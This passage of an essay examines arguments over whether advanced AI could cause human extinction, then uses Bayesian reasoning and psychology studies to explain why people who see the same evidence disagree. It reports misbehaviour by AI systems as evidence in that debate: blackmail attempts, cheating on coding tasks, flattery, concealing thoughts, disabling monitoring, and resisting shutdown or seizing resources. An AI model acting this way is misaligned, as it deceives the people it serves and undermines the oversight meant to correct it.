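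A story is more useful for answering the claim that AI has no way of killing everyone. To do that, the story only has to be possible, and critics can check each step, for example by asking biologists whether a germ could spread unnoticed and then respond to a chemical.

Reassuring scenarios need the same checks. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "we are here for the glorious future." With superintelligence, he said, "we can do anything else". The future he describes is as imaginary as Consensus-1. It assumes that a superintelligence would do what people want, which is the main point in dispute.

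Elon Musk is more guarded. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) reports that Musk predicts "an age of amazing abundance" but also sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots will murder everyone. The same article quotes Geoffrey Hinton: "My intuition is, we're toast." Hinton explicitly presents this prediction as an intuition.

Some people worried about AI list their premises instead of telling stories. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. They argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. They expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with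 anything like today's methods and understanding, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent it.

Critics can accept some of these premises and reject others. Games provide good evidence that AI can pass the human level quickly. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one. This evidence doesn't support the premise about wrong goals, which needs evidence about how training shapes what an AI pursues.

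### Projecting human traits onto machines

Several critics say the premises behind fears of superintelligence come from projecting human traits onto machines. The writer Venkatesh Rao made this case in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, when GPT-3 was a leading language model. He defines *hyperanthropomorphic projection* as attributing to AI "super" versions of traits that people see in themselves, such as intelligence, consciousness and intention, without a clear theory of what those traits are. He accepts ordinary fears about technology, such as trading programs that lose billions, but rejects the special fear of a superintelligence with hostile or indifferent aims.

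Rao thinks this fear makes sense only if two conditions hold. First, there must be something it is like to be the AI, which is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for having experiences. Second, those experiences must give the AI a better understanding of reality than people have. According to Rao, worriers argue about the second condition and skip the question of whether the AI experiences anything.

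Rao doesn't rule out conscious machines. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one by one with circuits that do the same job, and sees no good reason why its experience must disappear. But a child learns to separate itself from the world because its senses show it a real, orderly world. Rao thinks that text and pictures scraped from the internet aren't about the world in that way, so there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3. He compares talk of a superintelligent version to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

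The charge is useful because it identifies a premise that the worriers can examine, but they can reply that their argument doesn't need it. A chess program wins whether or not it experiences anything, and the same might be true of the danger from an AI that could plan, invent and persuade. One reader asked Rao whether he believed that nobody will ever build AIs that can make plans and invent technology, that such AIs won't want to crush humanity, or that they won't be able to. None of these answers depends on whether the AI has experiences. Rao would have to show that a system without experiences couldn't carry out such plans. Later language models make that harder to argue. Alexander (2026) notes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

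Rao makes a stronger argument when he warns against inferring general intelligence from one measurable ability. He writes that if thinking more moves ahead made something smarter, a printed bus timetable would be smarter than its readers. Pinker raises a related objection in a passage that Alexander quotes, saying that worriers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing AI, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. If he is right, worriers have mistaken a convenient idea, a single scale of intelligence, for a property of minds in general, which would be form A.

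Alexander answers that he needs to claim only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be better still, and that nobody has a convincing reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He also has evidence that abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. The AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. This is a good reply to the charge that a general scale is purely imaginary, but it doesn't settle Pinker's further point that even a very intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, and that this might slow it down.

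### Whose motives would a machine have?

Pinker has also accused people worried about AI of "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* reply that he has misunderstood the argument, which relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. An AI could seize a power station because it needs electricity, without any wish to dominate. Pinker's criticism therefore applies to people who imagine an AI that wants power for its own sake, but not to this argument.

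Yudkowsky makes the opposite charge. The artists described in *Read the Sequences*, who drew monsters carrying off women, gave an alien human desires without noticing. People who expect a very intelligent machine to be kind, because the wisest people they know are kind, may be doing the same. An alien would have evolved and might share our interest in food or warmth, but a machine needn't share even that. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect a realistic AI to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else, rather than hate them or run over them like a runaway lawnmower.

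Anyone who assumes that intelligence brings human kindness with it should defend that premise. But giving up the assumption that a machine will share our motives doesn't justify assuming that it won't. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further when they call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, and that claim needs evidence about training.

Some writers think it will be as hard to predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power as it would have been to predict from natural selection that people would come to love ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in a lifetime, while training adjusts every part of an AI's network directly. They compare training to upbringing, and argue that a child raised where everyone condemns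 lending money at interest will reliably come to condemn it too.

The reply weakens the analogy with evolution, but upbringing is also an imperfect model, since some children reject what everyone around them believes. Human motives wouldn't guarantee safety either. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because people's preferences differ and are often selfish.

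### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Other charges are about why people believe in the danger. The computer scientist Andrew Ng asked worried people how AI could cause extinction and reported their answers in his newsletter, The Batch (2023). They mentioned terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, or an AI driving humans to extinction inadvertently. A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he described why he thought knowledgeable people take extreme positions. Some begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, grow more alarmist, and then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. The letter also describes commercial motives. Companies that train large models have pushed for rules that would burden their competitors, and some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their products to attract investors.

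These explanations could all be true of some people, and AI could still be dangerous. Ng says that understanding people's motives helps him empathize with them, but he concedes in The Batch that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight". The same psychology applies to people who aren't worried. Pinker, for example, has publicly doubted these scenarios since 2018, so he also has a position to stay consistent with.

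In *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, the psychologist Iris Berent (2020) argues that stories of AI takeover arise because people confuse their fear of a thing with the thing being menacing, and so project menace onto artificial creatures such as the golem of Jewish legend. The confusion she describes is a plain case of the mind projection fallacy. Berent accepts that this doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible, but she calls such scenarios improbable. That claim needs evidence about robots, because her explanation of the fear would hold whether or not they were dangerous.

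The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. This is an especially poor objection to a hypothesis, because every hypothesis begins in somebody's imagination. But the origin of a belief can show how much weight to give to the person who holds it. If an expert would raise an alarm whether or not the danger was real, the alarm is not evidence of either danger or safety, as with the frightening arguments Cowen warned about.

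The commercial version of the explanation is also factually doubtful. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* presents the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the AI industry has imposed. But Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He adds that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that corporate strategy doesn't explain most of the worry, but weaker evidence that the worried researchers are right, because they may share a mistake.

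### "It sounds like science fiction"

Ng writes of "science-fiction dangers". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the catastrophic scenarios "preposterous", beginning with an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. Rao says he can't begin to understand or empathize with people who have a special fear of AI. These remarks describe how an idea strikes the speaker. People who say "It sounds like science fiction" are reporting that they have met the idea mainly in novels and films, and those who say "that would be weird" are reporting that it differs from what they are used to.

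Writers choose their plots to entertain, so a plot's appearance in fiction is weak evidence for or against its happening in reality. Novelists wrote about trips to the Moon long before anyone went there, and they have also written about travel back in time. How weird something seems depends on the observer's experience. A video call would have astonished someone in 1850 and bores most people now, though the physics behind it hasn't changed.

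Jaynes listed Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents move, among his heroes. Most geologists rejected the idea for half a century, and some thought it ridiculous. They also objected, more seriously, that Wegener couldn't identify a force strong enough to move a continent. Unlike the ridicule, this objection gave other scientists something to investigate.

A feeling of absurdity deserves more weight when the person has relevant experience. If an old mechanic says that an engine sounds wrong, the owner should have it checked, because the mechanic has often been right before. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence, so the intuitions of people who worry about it lack this support too. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are already showing signs of "weird alien drives". "Weird" compares the AI with what people expect, and an AI could have drives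 that seem strange to us but do no harm.

### The charge that no evidence could count

Barnett and his colleagues, who founded the automation company Mechanize, say that Yudkowsky and Soares lack evidence, and also call their theory "functionally unfalsifiable". They admit that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they say that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should make testable predictions about existing AIs. Without such predictions, they think it resembles theology, with long chains of reasoning about an all-powerful being that nobody has encountered.

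Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing systems, including Claude Opus 4, which attempted blackmail; models that chose to let a human die in a hypothetical test; a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks; and chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the examples fit a "human drives" theory better.

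Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object that, on this view, good behaviour never seems to count as evidence of good motives. They compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but they consider the idea implausible without specific evidence.

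The rules of probability support part of this complaint. If bad behaviour is evidence for alien drives, its absence must be evidence against them, but the two needn't be equally strong. Suppose a test has a 10 per cent chance of catching an AI attempting blackmail if the AI has alien drives, and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. Someone who initially gave alien drives a probability of 10 per cent should raise it to 53 per cent if the test catches blackmail, but lower it only to about 9 per cent if it doesn't. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat blackmail as strong evidence and friendliness as weak evidence. But they can't treat friendliness as no evidence unless an AI with alien drives would be exactly as likely to show it as one without them.

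The cookie example also makes the suspicion seem sillier than it is. People trust the colleague mostly because they know that hardly anyone poisons an office. The cookies themselves are little evidence of good intentions, since a poisoner would bring cookies too. There is no comparable track record for AIs more capable than people, so anyone applying the example to AI still has to justify starting with a similarly low credence in harmful intent.

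The "human drives" theory, like its rival, is not yet testable. Humans are generous and cruel, honest and deceitful, so almost anything an AI does will resemble something a human has done. When Yudkowsky and Soares point to AIs that act strangely in response to unusual prompts, Barnett and colleagues answer that future AIs needn't face such prompts. Barnett and colleagues would have to say in advance what behaviour would count as alien to make their theory testable.

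When a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter defended the worriers, arguing that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until AIs are very capable, so people have to reason about it in advance. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. This is a fair defence of reasoning ahead of the evidence, but such reasoning can't be more certain than its premises, and experiments can support or undermine a premise about what training does to a network.

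### Delayed tests and missing tests

People may call a claim untestable in two quite different situations. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758. He died in 1742, before the decisive test. But his contemporaries already had evidence, since comets had followed nearly the same path in 1531, 1607 and 1682. His claim was always testable, and people could reasonably believe it to some degree before the comet came back.

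If someone claims that all AIs are secretly hostile but will act exactly as friendly AIs would until they strike, every observation before the strike is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so none of these observations supports the claim. A reassuring claim can have the same problem. Someone who says that people will always fix AI in time may treat each accident as a lesson that led to a fix and each quiet year as proof that the fixes worked.

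The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does make a testable claim. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived, though Yudkowsky and Soares would need to say how long survival has to last. But the decisive test is to build a superintelligence, which may kill the people who run the test.

Evidence can bear on a claim without settling it. Suppose someone has a credence of 10 per cent that AI built with today's methods will end in catastrophe. Researchers plan a new experiment to see whether a leading model will secretly disable its monitoring. She gives this a probability of 60 per cent if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. If the model does it, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and her credence rises to 25 per cent.

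A colleague starts from the same 10 per cent. He thinks models often copy tricks from stories they have read, so he gives the result a 50 per cent probability even if the claim is false. His likelihood ratio is only 1.2. A third person insists that the claim fits any result equally well.

| | Probability of the result if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence after the result | Credence if the model leaves the monitoring alone |
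|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% | 5% |
| Her colleague | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 8% |
| The third person | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

After the experiment, the people debating it agree about what the model did but disagree about what it means. They need to find out how often a model would disable its monitoring if the danger weren't real, since arguing over whether the claim is "testable" won't help them. For example, they could remove similar stories from the model's training material and run the experiment again.

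Small disagreements about the ratio matter more as evidence accumulates. After three independent results of this kind, she would have a credence of 75 per cent and her colleague only 16 per cent, although they started with the same credence and saw the same experiments. If the three results came from near-identical versions of one model, they wouldn't be independent, and she should change her credence much less.

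A claim can also gain or lose support even if it is compatible with every result. No series of tosses strictly rules out that a coin favours heads, but 90 tails in 100 would make it very hard to believe. An experiment cannot support a claim that has been stretched until each result is exactly as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The third person has protected the claim from refutation in this way, so the experiment cannot confirm it either.

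### Answers that come too late

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, TIME, 3 October 2026). He says he isn't claiming precision. He uses the figure to stress that basic debates about AI's future and safety remain unresolved, and he believes that people can't expect to settle them until it is too late to change course. He wants a pause in AI development now.

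Unresolved debates alone wouldn't justify 50 per cent, for the same reason that total ignorance about "bloxors" doesn't. But Irving also gives reasons that people can examine. He thinks an AI could kill everyone with just four kinds of skill: hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AIs. He says that companies already train for very similar abilities, and that concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models.

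Researchers can measure all four skills in today's models, so Irving's case doesn't depend wholly on a test that comes too late. But these measurements are better evidence of what an AI could do than of what it would do. A hostile AI that is better at hiding its aims will also behave more like a friendly one in a test, which weakens good behaviour as evidence by bringing its likelihood ratio closer to 1. As AIs get better at concealment, people could therefore run more tests and still end up with less useful evidence about AI's motives.

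Irving has another reason to doubt that present tests will settle the matter. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a safety method could work on every model up to that point and fail on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think engineers must get alignment right before an AI can resist correction, because they won't get a second try.

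Barnett and colleagues answer that an AI can have some power without being all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, can resist being shut down in many circumstances, but it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them, as OpenAI did while its models became more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. This record is evidence that gradual correction works on models that can't yet resist it. The two sides disagree about how far that evidence applies to models that can resist, and they could learn something from how well each safety method keeps working from one generation of models to the next.

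Irving's view also creates a difficulty for the pause he recommends. If only building a superintelligence could settle the debates, a pause would postpone the danger without helping anyone learn who is right. Irving's new organization, Resolution, is looking for research that can provide answers earlier, so he presumably thinks that at least some are available before it is too late.

Some of the remaining questions concern predictions with dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the unfalsifiability essay and now works at Google DeepMind, talks to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The host introduces Kokotajlo as thinking that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrects him, saying he expects people to lose control to misaligned AIs only if companies don't slow down substantially.

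Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, though he expects that by the end of 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil puts the chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50.

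These forecasts will turn out right or wrong within a few years, but they are less informative about another *crux* in the conversation, a question whose answer would change what someone believes about the main claim. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how well AIs would treat people if they far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. In Bayesian terms, they need to decide how much more probable today's niceness is if later AIs will be nice than if they won't. Watching whether AIs stay this nice while gaining power would help with that estimate, provided the AIs aren't just getting better at seeming nice.

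## How the error turns disagreement into accusation

People who read the same evidence about AI differently often conclude that something is wrong with the other side, rather than that they started from different beliefs or trust different sources. Critics accuse worriers of craving attention or having joined a religion, and worriers accuse critics of being in denial or having money at stake. Some of these accusations are probably true, but people make them too readily when they think of a probability as a fact about the world.

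Suppose Leila puts the probability that AI is very dangerous at 63 per cent, and her friend Owen puts it at 18. If they think AI has a probability of being dangerous in the way that a mountain has a height, they will conclude that at least one figure is wrong. Each is fairly sure of their own, so each decides that the other has made a mistake and looks for the cause. Leila first supposes that Owen hasn't heard the news, and tells him. If he has heard it and still says 18, she wonders whether he is biased or can't think straight. If he is obviously clever, she may decide that he has some reason for not admitting what he can see. Owen reasons the same way about her.

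The fallacy alone doesn't lead Leila and Owen to accuse each other. Two careful surveyors can get different heights for a mountain without suspecting each other of anything. Even if probabilities were properties of the future, Leila could accept that she and Owen had both estimated one carefully from patchy evidence. She also has to assume that the fact is plain to see before she can conclude that something is wrong with Owen, rather than just that one of them is mistaken.

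If the figures are credences, they don't contradict each other, so it makes sense to ask what each person knows and how they interpreted it. The answers may show that one of them reasoned badly, but neither has grounds to suspect this merely because the numbers differ.

### Expecting other people to see the same thing

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward called Leila's extra assumption *naive realism* in a 1996 chapter. In their account, people assume that they see things as they really are, so they expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree. If somebody doesn't, they suppose that the person is uninformed, too lazy or irrational to draw the right conclusion, or biased by ideology or self-interest.

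For her doctoral thesis at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to get about half of the songs right, but the listeners named only 3 out of 120. Tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only knocks. In effect, they treated something in their own minds as though it were in the sound. The thesis was unpublished, so it is better as an illustration than as proof of how common the mistake is.

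Researchers have tested a related tendency, the *false consensus effect*, much more often. In 1977 Ross and two colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that 62 per cent of other students would agree, while those who refused guessed that 67 per cent would refuse. In 1985 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests of the effect and found it reliable.

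It isn't always a mistake, though. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that a student who knows nothing about the others can reasonably treat her own choice as a sample of one. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 2/3 that the next student will choose as she did, which is close to both groups' guesses. She would be wrong to keep giving her own choice extra weight after learning what many others chose, and later experiments found that people do this. So before Leila asks Owen, she can reasonably expect him to agree with her. Once he has answered, she should count his reaction as well as her own.

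### How one statement can drive people apart

In chapter 5 of his textbook, under "Converging and diverging views", Jaynes showed why shared information needn't bring people closer to agreement, even if they all reason perfectly. Naive realists expect it to bring reasonable people together.

In his example, Mr N claims on television that a widely used drug is unsafe. Three viewers, Mr A, Mr B and Mr C, all think he would certainly say this if the drug were unsafe, but they disagree about whether he would also say it if the drug were safe. Mr A trusts him completely, Mr B thinks he is too quick to believe bad news, and Mr C thinks he would say anything for publicity.

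| | Credence that the drug is safe, before | Probability that Mr N would make the claim even if the drug were safe | Credence that the drug is safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Mr B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Mr C | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem. For Mr A, it is 0.9 × 0.01 divided by (0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1), or about 0.08. Mr A and Mr B disagreed sharply before the broadcast and nearly agree after it. Mr A and Mr C had the same credence beforehand, but now one would refuse the drug and the other would go on taking it. They reached different conclusions because they disagree about Mr N, but someone who knew only that they had watched the same programme might think that one of them had ignored it.

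None of these viewers became more confident that the drug was safe, because none thought Mr N was more likely to attack a safe drug than an unsafe one. If people disagree about that too, the same statement can make some of them more confident and others less. The invented numbers below show how this could happen with AI.

Leila and Owen both start with a credence of 30 per cent that AI is very dangerous, or odds of 3 to 7. A researcher at an AI company then says publicly that it is. Leila thinks few people would risk their careers over a danger they hadn't seen, so she gives the statement a probability of 0.4 if AI is very dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Owen thinks a company with a dangerous product would keep its staff quiet, while one with a harmless product would be glad to have it sound powerful. He gives the statement a probability of 0.2 if AI is very dangerous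 and 0.4 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of one half.

Leila: 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, a credence of 63 per cent

Owen: 3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14, a credence of 18 per cent

Leila and Owen agreed exactly until they heard the same warning, and both applied Bayes' theorem correctly. If a researcher at another company repeats the warning and they treat it as independent evidence, Leila's estimate will rise to 87 per cent and Owen's will fall to 10. Leila will think that Owen gets more stubborn as he gets more evidence, while Owen will think that she keeps falling for the same trick.

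One of them may be wrong about how researchers behave. That question is about companies and careers, and there is far more evidence about those than about the future of AI. But they will discuss it only if each asks why the other changed their estimate.

### When disagreement is evidence against someone

A disagreement can still be a good reason to trust somebody less. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that a bridge is unsafe, and an engineer tells her that it is safe. She thinks that 80 per cent of engineers are careful and that careful engineers are right 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are right half the time. After hearing him, she should be only 66 per cent sure that the bridge is unsafe, and her confidence that he is careful should fall from 80 per cent to 59.

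| Her credence that the bridge is unsafe, before | After he says it is safe | Her credence that he is careful, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 80% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 44% |

If she had no view of her own, his answer would greatly change her opinion of the bridge but not her opinion of him. If she were certain, she would learn nothing about the bridge from his answer, and only her opinion of him would change greatly. Someone who treats her own view as a plain fact reasons like the woman in the bottom row. If another engineer disagreed with her, she would distrust him too, and her view of the bridge would stay the same.

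Jaynes applied similar reasoning to the news in the same part of his book. He wrote that scientists reach agreement quickly because they trust one another's honesty, and that a reported experiment turns out to be wrong only about once a decade. But he called virtually all news reporting selective and distorted, and thought reporters designed it to indoctrinate people. He also wrote that all the major US networks had faked some videotapes of supposed news events.

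In *ed jaynes outta control*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) didn't know whether to be more disturbed by Jaynes's faith in experiments or by his view of reporters. He warned that extreme scepticism can become a kind of credulity. Someone who regards all reporting as propaganda can't learn from any of it and ends up believing whatever sounds good to him.

Several readers defended Jaynes. One pointed out that NBC apologized in 1993 for using incendiary devices to make sure a truck caught fire in a televised crash test. Gelman replied that this was no basis for a claim about all the networks. Another reader supplied more of the passage, in which Jaynes gave his evidence of bad faith, which was that reporters' choice of words and tone of voice always shifted the bias in the same direction.

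A viewer with firm opinions might hear such a shift even in a fair report. In an experiment published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side. Jaynes's impression of the reporters he watched is therefore weak evidence that they intended to deceive him, though the experiment doesn't show that they were fair.

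Jaynes could be just as severe about physicists. He recalled making "strenuous efforts" to understand Oppenheimer's arguments for quantum theory as rational thought, without ever succeeding, and said the theory had always seemed to him more like a religion than a science. This was an honest report of his impression, but physicists could fairly answer that his failure to follow an argument is a fact about him rather than about the argument.

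### What Aumann's theorem requires

Leila and Owen disagree after hearing the warning because they already held different beliefs about researchers. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start out with the same beliefs about everything and have *common knowledge* of each other's credences in a claim, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

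They don't have to share their evidence. Suppose somebody draws one of nine tickets, numbered 1 to 9, from a hat. Ruth and Sam want to know whether the number is in the pair 3–4. Someone privately tells Ruth whether it is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and privately tells Sam whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or just 9. Each knows how the other's numbers are grouped. The number drawn is 1.

Ruth knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she announces a credence of 1/3. Sam knows it is between 1 and 4, so he announces 1/2. Ruth learns that he has the group 1–4, since otherwise he would have said 0. If her group had been 4–6, she would now know the ticket was a 4 and would say 1. She repeats 1/3 instead, so Sam rules out the 4 and comes down to 1/3 as well.

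They have reached agreement by announcing only their credences. Sam learned the most when Ruth kept her credence the same, because he knew what she would have said if her information had been different. Economists later proved that people who take turns announcing their credences will always end up agreeing if the number of possibilities is finite and they meet Aumann's other conditions.

Two people who agree can still be wrong, and they may not have used all the evidence they have between them. Suppose Ruth sees how one fair coin landed and Sam sees how another landed. Each has a credence of 1/2 that the coins match, and each knows that the other does too. They agree, but they could find out the answer at once by telling each other what they saw.

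Arguments about AI rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Two people have the same priors only if they had the same credences about everything before either had any evidence, including credences about how a researcher would behave if AI were dangerous. Leila and Owen both said 30 per cent, but they could still have had different priors. Unlike Ruth and Sam, they also can't work out exactly what the other would have said in every other situation. And people often misapply Bayes' theorem or don't use it at all.

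Some writers have nevertheless used the theorem to criticize people who disagree. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by Tyler Cowen and the economist Robin Hanson, argues that typical disagreements are dishonest, largely because each person deceives himself into thinking that he reasons better than the others. This criticism applies to both parties in a dispute. Aumann proved that two people who meet his conditions can't knowingly disagree, but he didn't show which of them should change their mind if they do. So neither Leila nor Owen can use the theorem to show that the other is the dishonest one.

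### Where people locate their uncertainty

Jaynes partly blamed language for the fallacy. *Bayesian Programming* quotes his complaint that English has an almost universal tendency "to disguise epistemological statements" by giving them the grammar of statements about the world.

In their 1982 essay "Variants of Uncertainty", Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished uncertainty that people attribute to their own minds, such as whether they got a quiz question right, from uncertainty that they attribute to the world, such as whether the home team will win. They suggested testing which kind someone has in mind by asking whether "my probability is" or "the probability is" sounds better. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, note that Kahneman and Tversky relied on readers' intuitions for this and gave no data.

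Some evidence suggests that the distinction affects what people choose. In studies described in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017), people who imagined betting on a die preferred one that somebody was about to roll to one that had already landed out of sight, although the odds are the same. In real situations, however, people preferred to guess after the roll.

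The distinction may also affect how extreme people's probabilities are. In research on a basketball tournament, people broadly agreed about which teams were stronger, because the organizers had ranked them. Those who thought the results were knowable in advance gave probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than those who thought they were random. A similar pattern appeared across a range of other subjects. If it extends to AI, two people could agree about all the evidence and still give probabilities of 90 and 70 per cent, because one thinks a well-informed person could know the future and the other thinks it is partly random. Each might then accuse the other of misreading the evidence.

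### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

Fox and Ülkümen tested how the wording of a forecast affects what people think it is based on. They asked 192 people online to rate eight sentences, each giving an 80 per cent probability of rain the next day, on a scale from 1 (the speaker's own opinion) to 4 (objective facts, computation or consensus). "I'd say there is an 80% chance" averaged 1.81, and "There is an 80% chance" averaged 3.01. Across all eight sentences, impersonal wording raised the rating by about one point, although the speaker could have had the same grounds in each case. Headline writers made a similar change to Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 when they left out "personally".

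Listeners may also expect a speaker who says "I" to be more certain before giving advice. In a 2016 study by Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen, which Juanchich and colleagues describe, participants judged how certain someone should be before advising a patient to take a new treatment. They set the minimum at about 60 per cent for a speaker who used the impersonal form and 69 per cent for one who used "I am". Speakers who said "I am" seemed more knowledgeable in one of Løhre and Teigen's experiments, but two others found no significant difference.

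Juanchich and colleagues found no detectable difference in how much two forecasters seemed to disagree when both said "it is" rather than "I am". They had expected "it is" to make the disagreement seem sharper, as it might if the phrase makes a forecast sound like a fact. In their test, 212 people each read two rain forecasts from different television channels that gave different probabilities, either both with "I am" or both with "it is". On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the disagreement at 3.70 on average with "I am" and 3.64 with "it is".

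This result counts against the idea that impersonal grammar by itself makes disagreements look worse. It is less informative about accusations, because the participants judged strangers who disagreed about the weather. They had no opinion of their own to defend, and nobody asked them whether either forecaster was foolish or dishonest. A direct test would have people state their own credence, meet someone with a different one, and explain the difference.

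The same participants also tended to copy the wording they had just heard. When a speaker in a short dialogue used "I am" to say how certain an exam result was, 64 per cent chose an "I am" sentence to contradict her. When she used "it is", 70 per cent chose "it is". So one person who presents an opinion as a fact may lead others to reply in the same way.

In another experiment, 131 students at a Norwegian university chose whether "I am not certain" or "it is not certain" sounded more natural for each of ten statements. They chose "I am" 88 per cent of the time for facts anyone could look up, such as whether Lithuania is south of Latvia, 64 per cent for future events people can partly predict, and 37 per cent for things nobody can know for certain. Three quarters preferred "it is not certain" for the claim that Robin Hood really lived. But he either lived or he didn't, so the uncertainty can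 only be in the minds of the people who wonder about it.

If this is a general habit, people will be most inclined to attribute uncertainty to the world on questions that nobody can check, including where advanced AI is heading. But the evidence is thin, because only two of the ten statements were about unknowable things, and the students split almost evenly on one of those two, which was about life on other planets.

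Speakers may benefit from the impersonal form. In experiments reported in *When leaders disclose uncertainty* (Løhre and Teigen, 2023), participants thought leaders who were uncertain about a decision were more competent if they said "It is uncertain" than if they said "I am uncertain". The overall difference was 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Yet when asked directly, participants said that leaders should be open about uncertainty and not play it down. A conference poster by Løhre (2020) reports that people accept either kind of uncertainty as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information.

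Experts might not lose as much credibility by saying "I". Juanchich and colleagues gave 81 psychology students in Birmingham football predictions from a man described either as an expert or as someone who knew little about the league. The expert seemed more knowledgeable when he said "I am", and the novice when he said "it is". An earlier, unpublished study had found that most people would rather follow a professor's advice when it was worded with "I" and an undergraduate's when it was worded with "it". If this holds more widely, an AI researcher may lose no credibility by saying "I think", but the Birmingham sample was small.

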